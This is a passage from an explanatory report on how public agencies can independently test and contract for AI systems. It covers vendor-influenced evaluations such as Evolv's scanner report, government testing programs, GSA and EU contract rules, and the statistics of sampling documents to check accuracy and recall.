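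NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback through tracked changes and hadn't edited the report directly. It said the evaluators approved any changes to their comments, and the center hadn't edited individual ratings. It also said that such reports are observations of a demonstration and "not research output or a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv was wrong to advertise the report as independent validation, whoever made the edits.

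Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It told IPVM that it had never asked the center to change a score, although IPVM quotes an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether the center could delete one. Its main defense was that publishing the details would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past its scanners, and that customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. The first point has some merit, since a list of the knives that a scanner misses would help someone planning an attack. But a report could give the rate at which the scanner missed knives without identifying which kinds.

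In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv for deceptive marketing and settled with the company the same day. The agency alleged that Evolv's scanners missed some weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, someone brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the share of people without a weapon who set it off rose to about 50 percent. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint also alleged that Evolv hadn't disclosed that it helped design the NCS4 test, worked with the center to remove negative information and sponsored its luncheons.

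The settlement bars Evolv from making misleading claims about how well its products work or about tests of them. It also allowed some schools to cancel their contracts, but not schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying them. According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

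Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations, saying that they concerned past marketing language and that the FTC hadn't challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The settlement included no financial penalty. Evolv (2025) later announced that 92 percent of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts. Those customers may have been satisfied with the scanners, but some may have stayed because replacing them during a school year would be difficult, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the scanners detect knives.

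Evolv now lists several other outside evaluators, including the Transportation Security Administration and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory. The laboratory gives its report to authorized organizations on request. Evolv commissioned another test from the company Metrix NDT and shares the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. A school can use a confidential report when choosing a scanner, but parents and journalists can't compare it with what the vendor advertises.

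### Who could evaluate government AI

NCS4 belonged to a public university, but Evolv still influenced its test. For a public buyer, it matters more who selects the evaluator, who pays, who holds the test data and who decides what to publish. The table gives the usual answers for the main kinds of evaluation, although individual contracts can differ.

| Evaluation | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who holds the test data | Who decides on publication | What it usually tests |
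|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or firm | Vendor | Product in general |
| Firm hired by the buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer or firm | Buyer | System in use |
| Buyer's own staff | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | System in use |
| USAi test suite | GSA | Taxpayers | GSA | GSA | Models in general |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Government | Taxpayers | NIST | NIST | Models on set tasks |
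| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Taxpayers | Institute | Institute | Advanced models |
| Audit office or inspector general | The office itself | Taxpayers | Office, using agency records | Office | System in use |

A firm hired by the vendor is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. It may still do useful work. ShotSpotter's vendor hired Edgeworth Economics, which correctly added up the errors that police had reported but used the vendor's definition of accuracy. A vendor is unlikely to pay an evaluator to challenge the definition that makes its product look best.

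If the buyer hires the evaluator, the vendor has less influence, but the buyer may also dislike bad news. The Post Office ended an investigation of Horizon by the accountants Second Sight after they raised problems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a similar experience at Eticas, which carried out three audits of deployed systems in Latin America for governments or development funders. Two of the audits were never published.

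One of the unpublished reports concerned the child-welfare scoring system that largely detected poverty. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families, even though its main performance figure, an area under the curve of 0.94, sounds excellent. Caseworkers needed to know the miss rate so they wouldn't assume a child without an alert was safe.

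The third audit covered Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the software's warnings were right for 68 percent of the men it flagged but only 39 percent of the women. Since the same organization carried out all three audits, the clients account for the difference in what was published. A buyer and evaluator can largely avoid this problem by agreeing, before either knows the results, to publish them.

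An agency's own staff know its cases best, but they have to report problems to the managers who bought the system. Another public body could select the evaluator and receive the report at the same time as the agency.

### Shared testing and local testing

Shared government testing can save agencies from repeating each other's work. GSA's USAi test suite, for example, compares leading models before agencies use them. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a broader program, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) says it keeps the test data hidden so that developers can't train their models on it, runs the tests itself, and publishes each named model's scores with their uncertainty.

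The program is still small and voluntary. It started with results from one model on three tests, which covered quantum dots, genomics data and video events. Developers decide whether to submit a model, so a vendor that expects a low score can decline to take part. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests. Other organizations can submit their own data and tasks, though NIST will accept very few outside tests in the first phase. A benefits agency could, for example, contribute thousands of pay slips with names and account numbers removed, and learn how well several models read them without running the tests itself.

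NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting results on NIST's tests to match results on new data and tasks. Even a test on the agency's own pay slips would cover only part of the system. The agency also needs to know how the vendor's software prepares blurry scans, how many documents it hands back, and whether caseworkers notice its mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and checks how well their safeguards hold up. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that institutes like this have no mandate to examine systems already in use or how those systems affect the people they score and serve. Their own organization audits deployed systems, so it would benefit from more spending on such audits. The distinction is still real, because a model that refuses to help a hacker may misread a pay slip.

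In 2026, politicians and company leaders also proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These evaluators could learn a lot about a model before its release, but they wouldn't see what happens when a benefits office later uses it.

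Audit offices and inspectors general are the evaluators most independent of both the vendor and the agency. Officials in New York and Chicago used police and city records to examine ShotSpotter and published results that the vendor disliked. But an audit office can't examine every contract, and its findings often come late. New York's audit came out only after the city had paid the vendor more than $45 million. The audit also depended on what officers had recorded.

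These arrangements could complement one another. NIST could test a model once for everyone, an evaluator assigned from a shared pool could test the vendor's system on each agency's cases, and an audit office could backcheck some of the evaluator's results. The Gujarat experiment supports the general idea of combining assignment, a shared pool and backchecks, but it doesn't show how well the combination would work for AI.

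### Cost, skills, secrets and access

People often object to the cost of independent evaluation. Gujarat's flat fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, because it covered work that auditors had been skipping. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant, including backchecks and pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these estimates rest on strong assumptions, and the dollar amounts can't be applied to AI. How much to spend on evaluating a system should depend partly on the harm its mistakes could do, so a tool that helps decide who gets government benefits deserves more spending than one that summarizes meetings.

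Vendors could pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Suppose 30 agencies each pay a vendor $2 million a year, and each vendor must put 1 percent of that into a shared fund. The fund would raise $600,000 a year, enough for four evaluators at $150,000 each. The vendors would probably recover some of the money through higher prices, but none of them could reward or dismiss an evaluator. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would pay such a charge willingly or try to gain control of the fund.

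There may also be too few qualified evaluators. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a UK government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance services in 2024, of which only 84 specialized in it. They also cite a survey in which 37 percent of people who described themselves as working in algorithm auditing had ever taken part in an audit. They argue that skills follow funding. Evidence from Gujarat gives this some support, since more auditors volunteered for the better-paid work than the researchers needed. But Gujarat already had dozens of certified audit firms. Where only one or two firms can evaluate a type of AI system, random assignment would make little difference, and offering higher fees may only raise their prices. Universities could add some capacity and, like Gujarat's engineering colleges, backcheck work that they don't compete for.

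Even a simple evaluation can be useful. Eticas did 13 lighter assessments of AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, using methods that other teams can reuse. It found practical improvements in every project, such as removing farmers' identities from a Ugandan coffee dataset before publishing it. Assessments like these can find problems while they are still easy to fix, but they don't replace measuring error rates.

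Vendors also worry about trade secrets. An evaluator can often measure a model's performance by giving it test cases and checking the answers, without seeing its code or training data. In Gujarat, auditors could measure what came out of a plant's pipes and boilers without knowing how it made its products. NIST treats submitted models and data as controlled information but publishes the scores. Some tests require access to more than the outputs, such as tests to find out why a model treats two groups differently. For these, the evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement that protects the code but still allows publication of the error rates.

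Access to the system is a harder problem than payment because a vendor that controls access can effectively choose its evaluator, whoever pays. Evolv refused access to IPVM but granted it to NCS4. Amnesty International had money and expertise but couldn't get access to the welfare system in Telangana. The developer of Robot Laura supplied the 2,874 hospital records that the evaluators used, so it could have influenced the results through its choice of records. An evaluator that needs future access from a vendor may also hesitate to criticize it.

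A public buyer can make evaluators less dependent on the vendor by giving them its records and a login to the system. But it can't give them logs that only the vendor holds, or an old version of the model that the vendor has deleted. To get those, the buyer has to make it a condition of the purchase that the vendor give access to an evaluator the buyer chooses.

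## Contract terms that let a public buyer check an AI system

An agency has the most leverage to negotiate access before it signs the contract. Once the agency depends on a system, the vendor can refuse to provide logs or charge extra for them. The agency therefore needs to secure the following rights in advance, listed roughly in the order it will use them: to test the system before award, obtain logs and outputs, test the system in operation, be told about changes, publish or share results, and withhold payment, suspend the system or end the contract.

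Two sets of rules cover much of this for US federal agencies. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, has applied to new solicitations since about October 2025. It instructs agencies, so it binds vendors only through the terms agencies write into contracts. GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026, supplies some of those terms.

The GSA clause covers only products that use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. It would cover the benefits agency's document checker if an LLM reads the pay slips, but probably not a model like the one FEMA used to assess damage from aerial images.

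### Testing before award

An agency that can't test a product before choosing it has to compare figures that each vendor measured on its own data. M-25-22 encourages agencies to test products while evaluating offers and advises them to keep their test data from the vendor. A vendor that has seen the test data, such as a set of pay slips, could adjust its system to read those slips well without improving it on others.

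Keeping test documents secret is harder when the vendor hosts the system, because the agency has to send them to the vendor's computers. The agency can still withhold the correct readings, send the documents to every bidder at the same time and allow only a few hours for the answers. It should also expect to need new documents for the next test. M-25-22 requires contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent. A losing bidder may never sign such a contract, so the agency would need to require the same promise from every bidder as a condition of taking part in the trial.

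### Obtaining logs and outputs

Without the system's records, an agency may know that an applicant lost benefits but not whether a misread document caused it. For each document, the agency needs a record of how the system read it, when, with which model version, and whether the system returned the document to a caseworker.

The GSA clause gives agencies some of this for AI agents and other systems that work in several steps. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the vendor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to collect this information through a documented software connection. But the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so an agency will get little information from a vendor that keeps few records. If the system lacks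 a required capability when the contract is awarded, the vendor can offer an interim substitute while it makes its best effort to build that capability.

Agencies should name any other logs they want. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated logs as government data. The final version excludes "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of the system's outputs, and a vendor might argue that this exclusion covers a list of errors or model versions.

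Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has stronger requirements for access to old versions of software. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or businesses, or help officials make them. When a department licenses proprietary software for such a system, it must keep the right to access and test every released version if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. It must also keep the right to let outsiders examine the software. If Britain's Post Office had held and used rights like these, an expert could have examined the version of Horizon that was running when a branch's money seemed to disappear.

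### Testing the system in operation

A trial before award covers the version the vendor offered, with the settings it had that day. Once the system is running, the agency needs to test the version its own staff use. If the vendor provides a separate account for testing, the agency may be testing a different setup.

The GSA clause gives the government fairly strong testing rights. The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the vendor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. The tests can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government could include accuracy on handwritten pay slips among those other factors.

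The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreements. Employees often accept these agreements by clicking a button, and the terms could include a ban on automated testing.

### Hearing about changes

If a vendor replaces a model without notice, the agency's last test no longer covers the system in use. M-25-22 advises agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. The GSA clause also requires the vendor to report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate or truthful. The vendor must explain the purpose of the change, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found.

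The vendor has seven calendar days to report a change, counted from the day it identifies the change. Suppose it updates the document checker on June 1, and accuracy on the 36,000 documents the system finishes each month falls from 97 to 93 percent. If the vendor identifies the problem six weeks later and reports it a week after that, it has met the deadline. By then the system has misread about 2,300 more documents than it would have without the update. A vendor that rarely tests its system may take longer to identify a problem.

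The duty also doesn't seem to cover drift that the vendor didn't cause, such as a drop in accuracy after a large employer redesigns its pay slips. An agency can cover these cases by requiring notice whenever accuracy falls below a stated level, whatever the cause, and by running its own test often enough to notice the drop.

Several of the clause's other duties also depend on the vendor's own judgment:

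| Vendor's duty under the GSA clause | What the vendor has to judge |
|---|---|
| Report a harmful change within seven days | Whether the change and the harm are material |
| Offer access to a replacement model before removing the old one | Which efforts to provide it are reasonable |
| Provide tools for testing the live system | What its best efforts amount to |
| Check subcontractors that handle government data | How much checking its best efforts require |
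| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Whether the violation is material |

These words still have legal force, since an agency can dispute the vendor's judgment and a court may eventually rule on it. But the vendor decides first, and the agency may never learn that there was anything to dispute. The government's rights to test and suspend the system don't depend on the vendor's judgment in this way.

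The duty to offer a replacement model alongside the old one could be especially useful. The agency should have access to both for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If it runs the same 40,000 documents through both models and they give different readings for 1,000, caseworkers need to reread only those 1,000 to learn which model is more accurate, because the models are either both right or both wrong on the other 39,000. At three minutes per document, the rereading would take 50 hours.

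A vendor that builds on another company's model may not control the timing, in which case it must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example of such a notice. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30, 61 days later. An agency whose vendor used that model would have had to fit its tests and any changes to its own procedures into what remained of that period.

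### Publishing and sharing results

If an agency can't share its test results, every other buyer must repeat the test or rely on the vendor. Some software licenses forbid customers to publish such results without the seller's permission. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

M-25-22 directed GSA to set up an online collection of AI purchasing resources for federal agencies to share. Only the executive branch has access, so it doesn't help a city or an applicant who wants to challenge a decision. Canada's directive makes more information public. For all but the lowest-impact systems, a department must get an expert review and publish it, or a plain-language summary of it, before using the system. The public learns something about the system's design, but the review comes too early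 to include results from actual use.

Under the United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, a public body must usually set at least three performance indicators for a contract worth more than £5 million, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the assessment. The act doesn't require the body to collect the underlying data itself, so a council could publish a good rating based entirely on the vendor's accuracy figure.

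A contract can let an agency publish error rates, the test method and the model version while keeping the test documents and the vendor's code confidential. It should also let the agency share the full results with other public buyers. Otherwise, a school that reads a confidential report, like the one on Evolv's scanners, can't warn other schools.

### Withholding payment, suspending and leaving

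Bad test results have little effect if the agency must keep paying for the system and using it. Standard US federal terms for commercial purchases let an agency require the vendor to correct a defective service at no extra charge, or seek a lower price when correction isn't possible. To use these terms, the agency has to show that the service fell short of what the contract required, which is hard if the contract provides for access to a document checker but sets no maximum error rate.

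The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of an LLM "at any time". A benefits agency could use this to stop wrongful refusals within a day, while a dispute over whether the vendor had breached the contract might take years, as it did in Indiana. Suspension doesn't settle who pays while the system is off, so the contract should cover that too.

To switch vendors, an agency needs its data in a form that the new vendor's system can read. M-25-22 requires agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by securing the right to move their data and models. The GSA clause requires the vendor to permanently delete government data when the contract closes, including copies and any model weights it adjusted for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects applicants' privacy but could destroy the evidence of past errors, so an agency that expects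 appeals should collect the records before the vendor deletes them.

### What European law leaves to the vendor

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including ones public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. But the provider can usually assess its own compliance with those rules. This applies to the systems the act lists under critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

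To self-assess under the EU AI Act, a provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. No outsider has to confirm that figure before the sale, although regulators can investigate later.

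Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception on the list. Their providers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognized technical standards that cover the requirements. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the procedures for those products, which often involve an outside body. According to the act's introductory text, limiting outside assessment is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety.

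The provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk. The act exempts some systems with listed uses if they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human decision, unless they profile people. A vendor could argue that a document checker only turns a pay slip into text, even though an applicant could lose benefits if it misreads the slip. The vendor has to document this reasoning, but the agency would be sensible to ask for the document and form its own view.

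After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a monitoring plan. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the act. The data can come from customers or other sources. This is a stronger duty than waiting for complaints, but the vendor is still monitoring itself, and Article 72 gives the buyer no general right to see the data. The act separately requires a public body using the system to monitor it and to keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

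Most high-risk duties under these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then can stay exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A benefits agency buying a system today may therefore have only its contract to rely on for several years.

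The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI can fill some of these gaps. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025, building on clauses that Amsterdam had developed. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns many of the AI Act's requirements, such as record-keeping and accuracy, into promises to the buyer and requires the vendor to cooperate with audits. A lighter version covers other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, but those that do must attach them to a main contract that covers payment, acceptance and liability, which the clauses omit. A buyer that copied only the model clauses could audit a vendor but might have no agreed way to reduce the vendor's fee.

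### The dispute over the GSA clause

The GSA clause went through two public drafts. The first, in March 2026, covered contracts for any kind of AI. It gave the government the right to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The second, published in June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), covered only LLMs that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several vendor protections added in the second draft, including one for trade secrets and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

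More than 75 comments followed, many of them still critical. The vendors' most persuasive objection was that the June draft made companies responsible for things they couldn't control. The draft contained four sets of requirements to pass down the supply chain, each for a different role, such as developing or operating a model. The problem was worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model may not know that the government uses it, and never receives government data.

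Nvidia warned that open developers couldn't meet the requirements and that the rule would exclude them from government contracts, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its own platform, objected to being responsible for how those models behave and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

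Excluding open-weight models would also have deprived buyers of a benefit. An agency that downloads a model can keep the exact version it tested, and the developer can't replace it. But a buyer needs someone to be accountable for the finished product, and Palantir's customers have a contract with Palantir.

Other complaints concerned cost and vague wording. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, argued that it was unclear when an LLM had "processed" government data. PSC (2026), a trade association, welcomed several of the June changes but wanted more time to comply and fewer burdens. The June draft also exempted products in which the LLM was incidental to the main purpose, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected disputes over which products qualified.

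The final clause met many of these objections. It doesn't apply to a contractor's internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, and it passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Vendors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control to developers of fully open models, meaning those whose code, training data and weights are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order.

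Civil liberties groups feared instead that officials could use contract terms on ideological bias to punish vendors whose systems gave answers the officials disliked. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", which it describes as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of prohibited "ideological dogma", and the June draft dropped the example but kept the general prohibition, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

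The final clause drops most of this language. Vendors must instead use reasonable efforts to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Vendors must still supply documents related to the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said that phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version reduced the room for political misuse but didn't eliminate it.

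Part of the trouble is that "bias" can mean either unequal error rates or ideological slant. A benefits agency needs to know whether its document checker misreads farm workers' pay slips more often than office workers', and it can find out by comparing error rates. An assessment of ideological slant in a chatbot's answer about immigration depends much more on who makes it.

The government's power to suspend a system also grew between drafts. The June draft let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", but the final wording has no such limit. This lets an agency act quickly to protect applicants, but also lets an official suspend a product for a poor reason.

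Secret tests could make such a decision hard to challenge. The June draft allowed unannounced tests and didn't require the government to disclose its benchmarks or methods in advance. An agency has good reasons to hide test cases, but it could still publish its definition of an error and its scoring rules beforehand. The vendor could then dispute a political standard without being able to prepare for the specific cases.

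### Holding a right and using it

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which makes it policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, so it is too early to know how often agencies will use the rights it gives them. Contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so many of those may not include it. Cities can copy the wording, but a small city may not be able to persuade a large vendor to accept it.

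An agency's right to test an LLM could lapse if nobody sets up the connection to the system, much as the Home Office's plan to check its tagging contractors' databases lapsed. The agency also needs people who can run the test and interpret the result.

The agency also needs its tests ready before the evaluation window opens. Zava argues that without a prepared set of tests, the window is "just a countdown". Vendors can also discontinue the testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on November 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire its model. A team that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them to choose a replacement model.

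The right to suspend a system is hard to use if nobody can do the work without it. If caseworkers take five minutes to read a document, the 36,000 documents the system finishes each month would take them 3,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time employees. An agency that has let those employees go may keep using a system it knows is faulty. The agency could instead plan to suspend only part of the service. Having caseworkers read the 1,800 handwritten pay slips would take 150 hours a month, about one employee's time, and would remove the system's worst errors.

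An agency can also make its rights harder to neglect by tying them to routine work. For example, the contract could make each quarterly payment depend on a test that the agency runs itself, with a deadline so that the agency can't delay payment by failing to test. The finance office would then have to ask for the result before each payment, even if the people who negotiated the contract had left.

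## How much checking a buyer needs

An agency that ties a payment to its own test has to decide how many documents to test. For example, a hypothetical system sorts the documents people submit with benefits applications. It flags urgent ones, such as eviction notices, for a caseworker to read the same day, and leaves the rest in a routine queue. The vendor reports that the system sorts 95 percent of documents correctly. If the true figure is 90 percent, the system makes twice as many mistakes as the vendor claims.

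### Enough documents to catch a false claim

The agency can draw documents at random, have caseworkers decide which are urgent, and count the system's mistakes. With a small sample, the count depends heavily on luck. Among 20 documents, a system that is 95 percent accurate makes one mistake on average and a system that is 90 percent accurate makes two, so finding two mistakes would barely help the agency tell which one it has.

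The agency might reject a claim that is true or accept one that is false. It could decide to run a 5 percent risk of the first mistake and a 20 percent risk of the second, which gives it an 80 percent chance of catching a system whose true accuracy is 90 percent. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an online statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of documents this takes:

N = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

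Here p₀ is the error rate the vendor claims, 0.05, and p₁ is the error rate the agency wants to catch, 0.10. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The test is one-sided because the agency doesn't mind if the system is better than the vendor claims.

N = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.3) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 150

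This is slightly too few, because the formula ignores that mistakes come in whole numbers. The handbook recommends adding 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀), or 20, for a total of 170. The agency would then reject the claim if it found 14 or more mistakes. A system that really was 95 percent accurate would fail this test a little less than 5 percent of the time, and a system that was 90 percent accurate would fail about 81 percent of the time. With 150 documents, the agency would have to reject the claim at 13 or more mistakes, and its chance of catching a false claim would be closer to 75 percent.

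An agency that receives 400,000 documents a month needs about the same sample as one that receives 40,000. The sample size depends much more on the gap between the claimed and true accuracy. Detecting that a system is only 93 percent accurate takes about 870 documents. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, factories that inspect shipments usually accept only a 10 percent risk of passing a bad one. At that stricter standard, the agency would need about 240 documents instead of 170.

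A system that passes may still be somewhat worse than the vendor claims, and the agency needs a larger sample if it wants to rule that out. *How many to sample?*, written for animal welfare inspections, calculates the sample size needed. When the true error rate is 5 percent, an inspector who wants 95 percent confidence should expect to need 312 cases to rule out a rate above 7.5 percent, and 1,564 to rule out a rate above 6 percent.

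An overall result can also hide poor performance on one type of document, such as handwritten letters. To have the same chance of catching a false claim in each of six groups, the agency needs 170 documents from each, or 1,020 in total. If two caseworkers spend five minutes each on every document, the reading takes 170 hours. If they disagree about one document in ten and a supervisor takes ten minutes to settle each dispute, that adds 17 hours. Four such tests a year would take 748 hours, or about two-fifths of one employee's time.

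Testing six groups also makes it more likely that one fails through bad luck. Even if the system is 95 percent accurate in every group, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will fail. The agency should therefore draw a second sample from any group that fails before penalizing the vendor. It also can't simply average the six results to estimate overall accuracy, since handwritten letters might make up a sixth of the sample but only a twentieth of the documents that arrive.

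### Errors that happen once in a thousand documents

The system might occasionally attach a document to the wrong person's file, which could cause one applicant to lose benefits and reveal another's finances. If this happens once in every 1,000 documents, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains no such error is 0.999ⁿ. The agency would therefore need to check about 3,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes per document. The sample of 170 would contain one only about 16 percent of the time.

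The same arithmetic limits what the agency can conclude from a clean result. If it checks n documents and finds none misfiled, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for medical trials. Unless the sample is very small, this is close to 3 ÷ n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use this "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. After 170 clean documents, the agency could rule out only rates above 1.8 percent, about 18 times the rate in this example.

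Finding rare errors usually takes less work if the agency looks where they leave traces. A simple program could compare the name on every document with the name on the file, and caseworkers could read only the mismatches. The agency could also investigate each time an applicant says a document has gone missing. These searches can find many more errors per hour than random reading, but they don't measure the error rate, because some errors leave no trace.

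### Why flagged documents aren't enough

Caseworkers already read every document the system flags, so the agency could count their corrections at almost no extra cost. But that count would leave out the urgent documents that the system failed to flag. Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in a month and the system sorts them like this:

| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
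| Not flagged | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,000 documents the system flagged, 800 were urgent, so its precision is 80 percent. But 5 percent of the 9,000 documents it didn't flag, or 450, were also urgent. The system therefore found 800 of the 1,250 urgent documents, a recall of 64 percent. More than a third of the urgent documents, such as eviction notices, went into the routine queue, where no one would read them that day.

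Overall accuracy doesn't show this either. The system sorted 9,350 documents (93.5 percent) correctly, close to the vendor's claim, but a system that never flagged anything would have scored 87.5 percent. A random sample of 170 documents would include only about 21 urgent ones, too few to measure recall precisely.

Reading more of the flagged documents can't show how many urgent documents the system missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same flagged documents. In one, every unflagged document is routine, and in the other, every unflagged document is urgent. Someone who reads only the flagged documents can't tell which case they are in, so recall in this example could be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent.

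A US border agency uses its Automated Targeting System to pick out travelers and cargo for inspection. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) found that the measures in the agency's reports on the system included the value of drugs seized and the number of travelers stopped from boarding. The system beat its target on every measure, but none of them covered its accuracy or false alarms, and seizure figures leave out whatever inspectors missed.

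The benefits agency can estimate recall by reading a random sample of unflagged documents. If it reads 300 and finds 15 urgent ones, its best estimate is that 5 percent of the 9,000 unflagged documents are urgent. The true share could plausibly be 3 to 8 percent, which means the system found between about half and three-quarters of the urgent documents. That range is wide, but 50 hours of reading would be enough to show that the system misses many urgent documents. If the agency found none among the 300, it could be 95 percent confident that the system had missed no more than about 90.

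Missing 90 urgent documents would be a modest loss if 1,250 were urgent, but if only 100 of the month's documents were urgent, the system could have missed most of them. The contract should therefore set a standard for recall as well as for overall accuracy, and require recall to be calculated from the urgent documents that caseworkers find. Calculating it from the number of flags would repeat the mistake in New York's ShotSpotter formula.

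### How large a penalty has to be

Tests can also discourage false reports, if the vendor expects to lose more from a false report than it gains. Suppose the vendor receives a $100,000 bonus for each year in which it reports at least 95 percent accuracy. Call this gain g. If the vendor reports falsely, it keeps g whether or not anyone finds out, and pays a penalty F if the agency detects the false report, which happens with probability p. Its expected profit from the false report is g − pF. A vendor that cares only about money is therefore deterred only if

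pF ≥ g, or F ≥ g ÷ p

With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain, or $500,000.

If the agency also takes back the bonus, a vendor it catches loses g as well as F. The expected profit becomes g − p(g + F), so the penalty has to be at least g(1 − p) ÷ p, which is four times the gain, or $400,000. The penalty can be smaller, but a vendor the agency catches still pays $500,000 in total.

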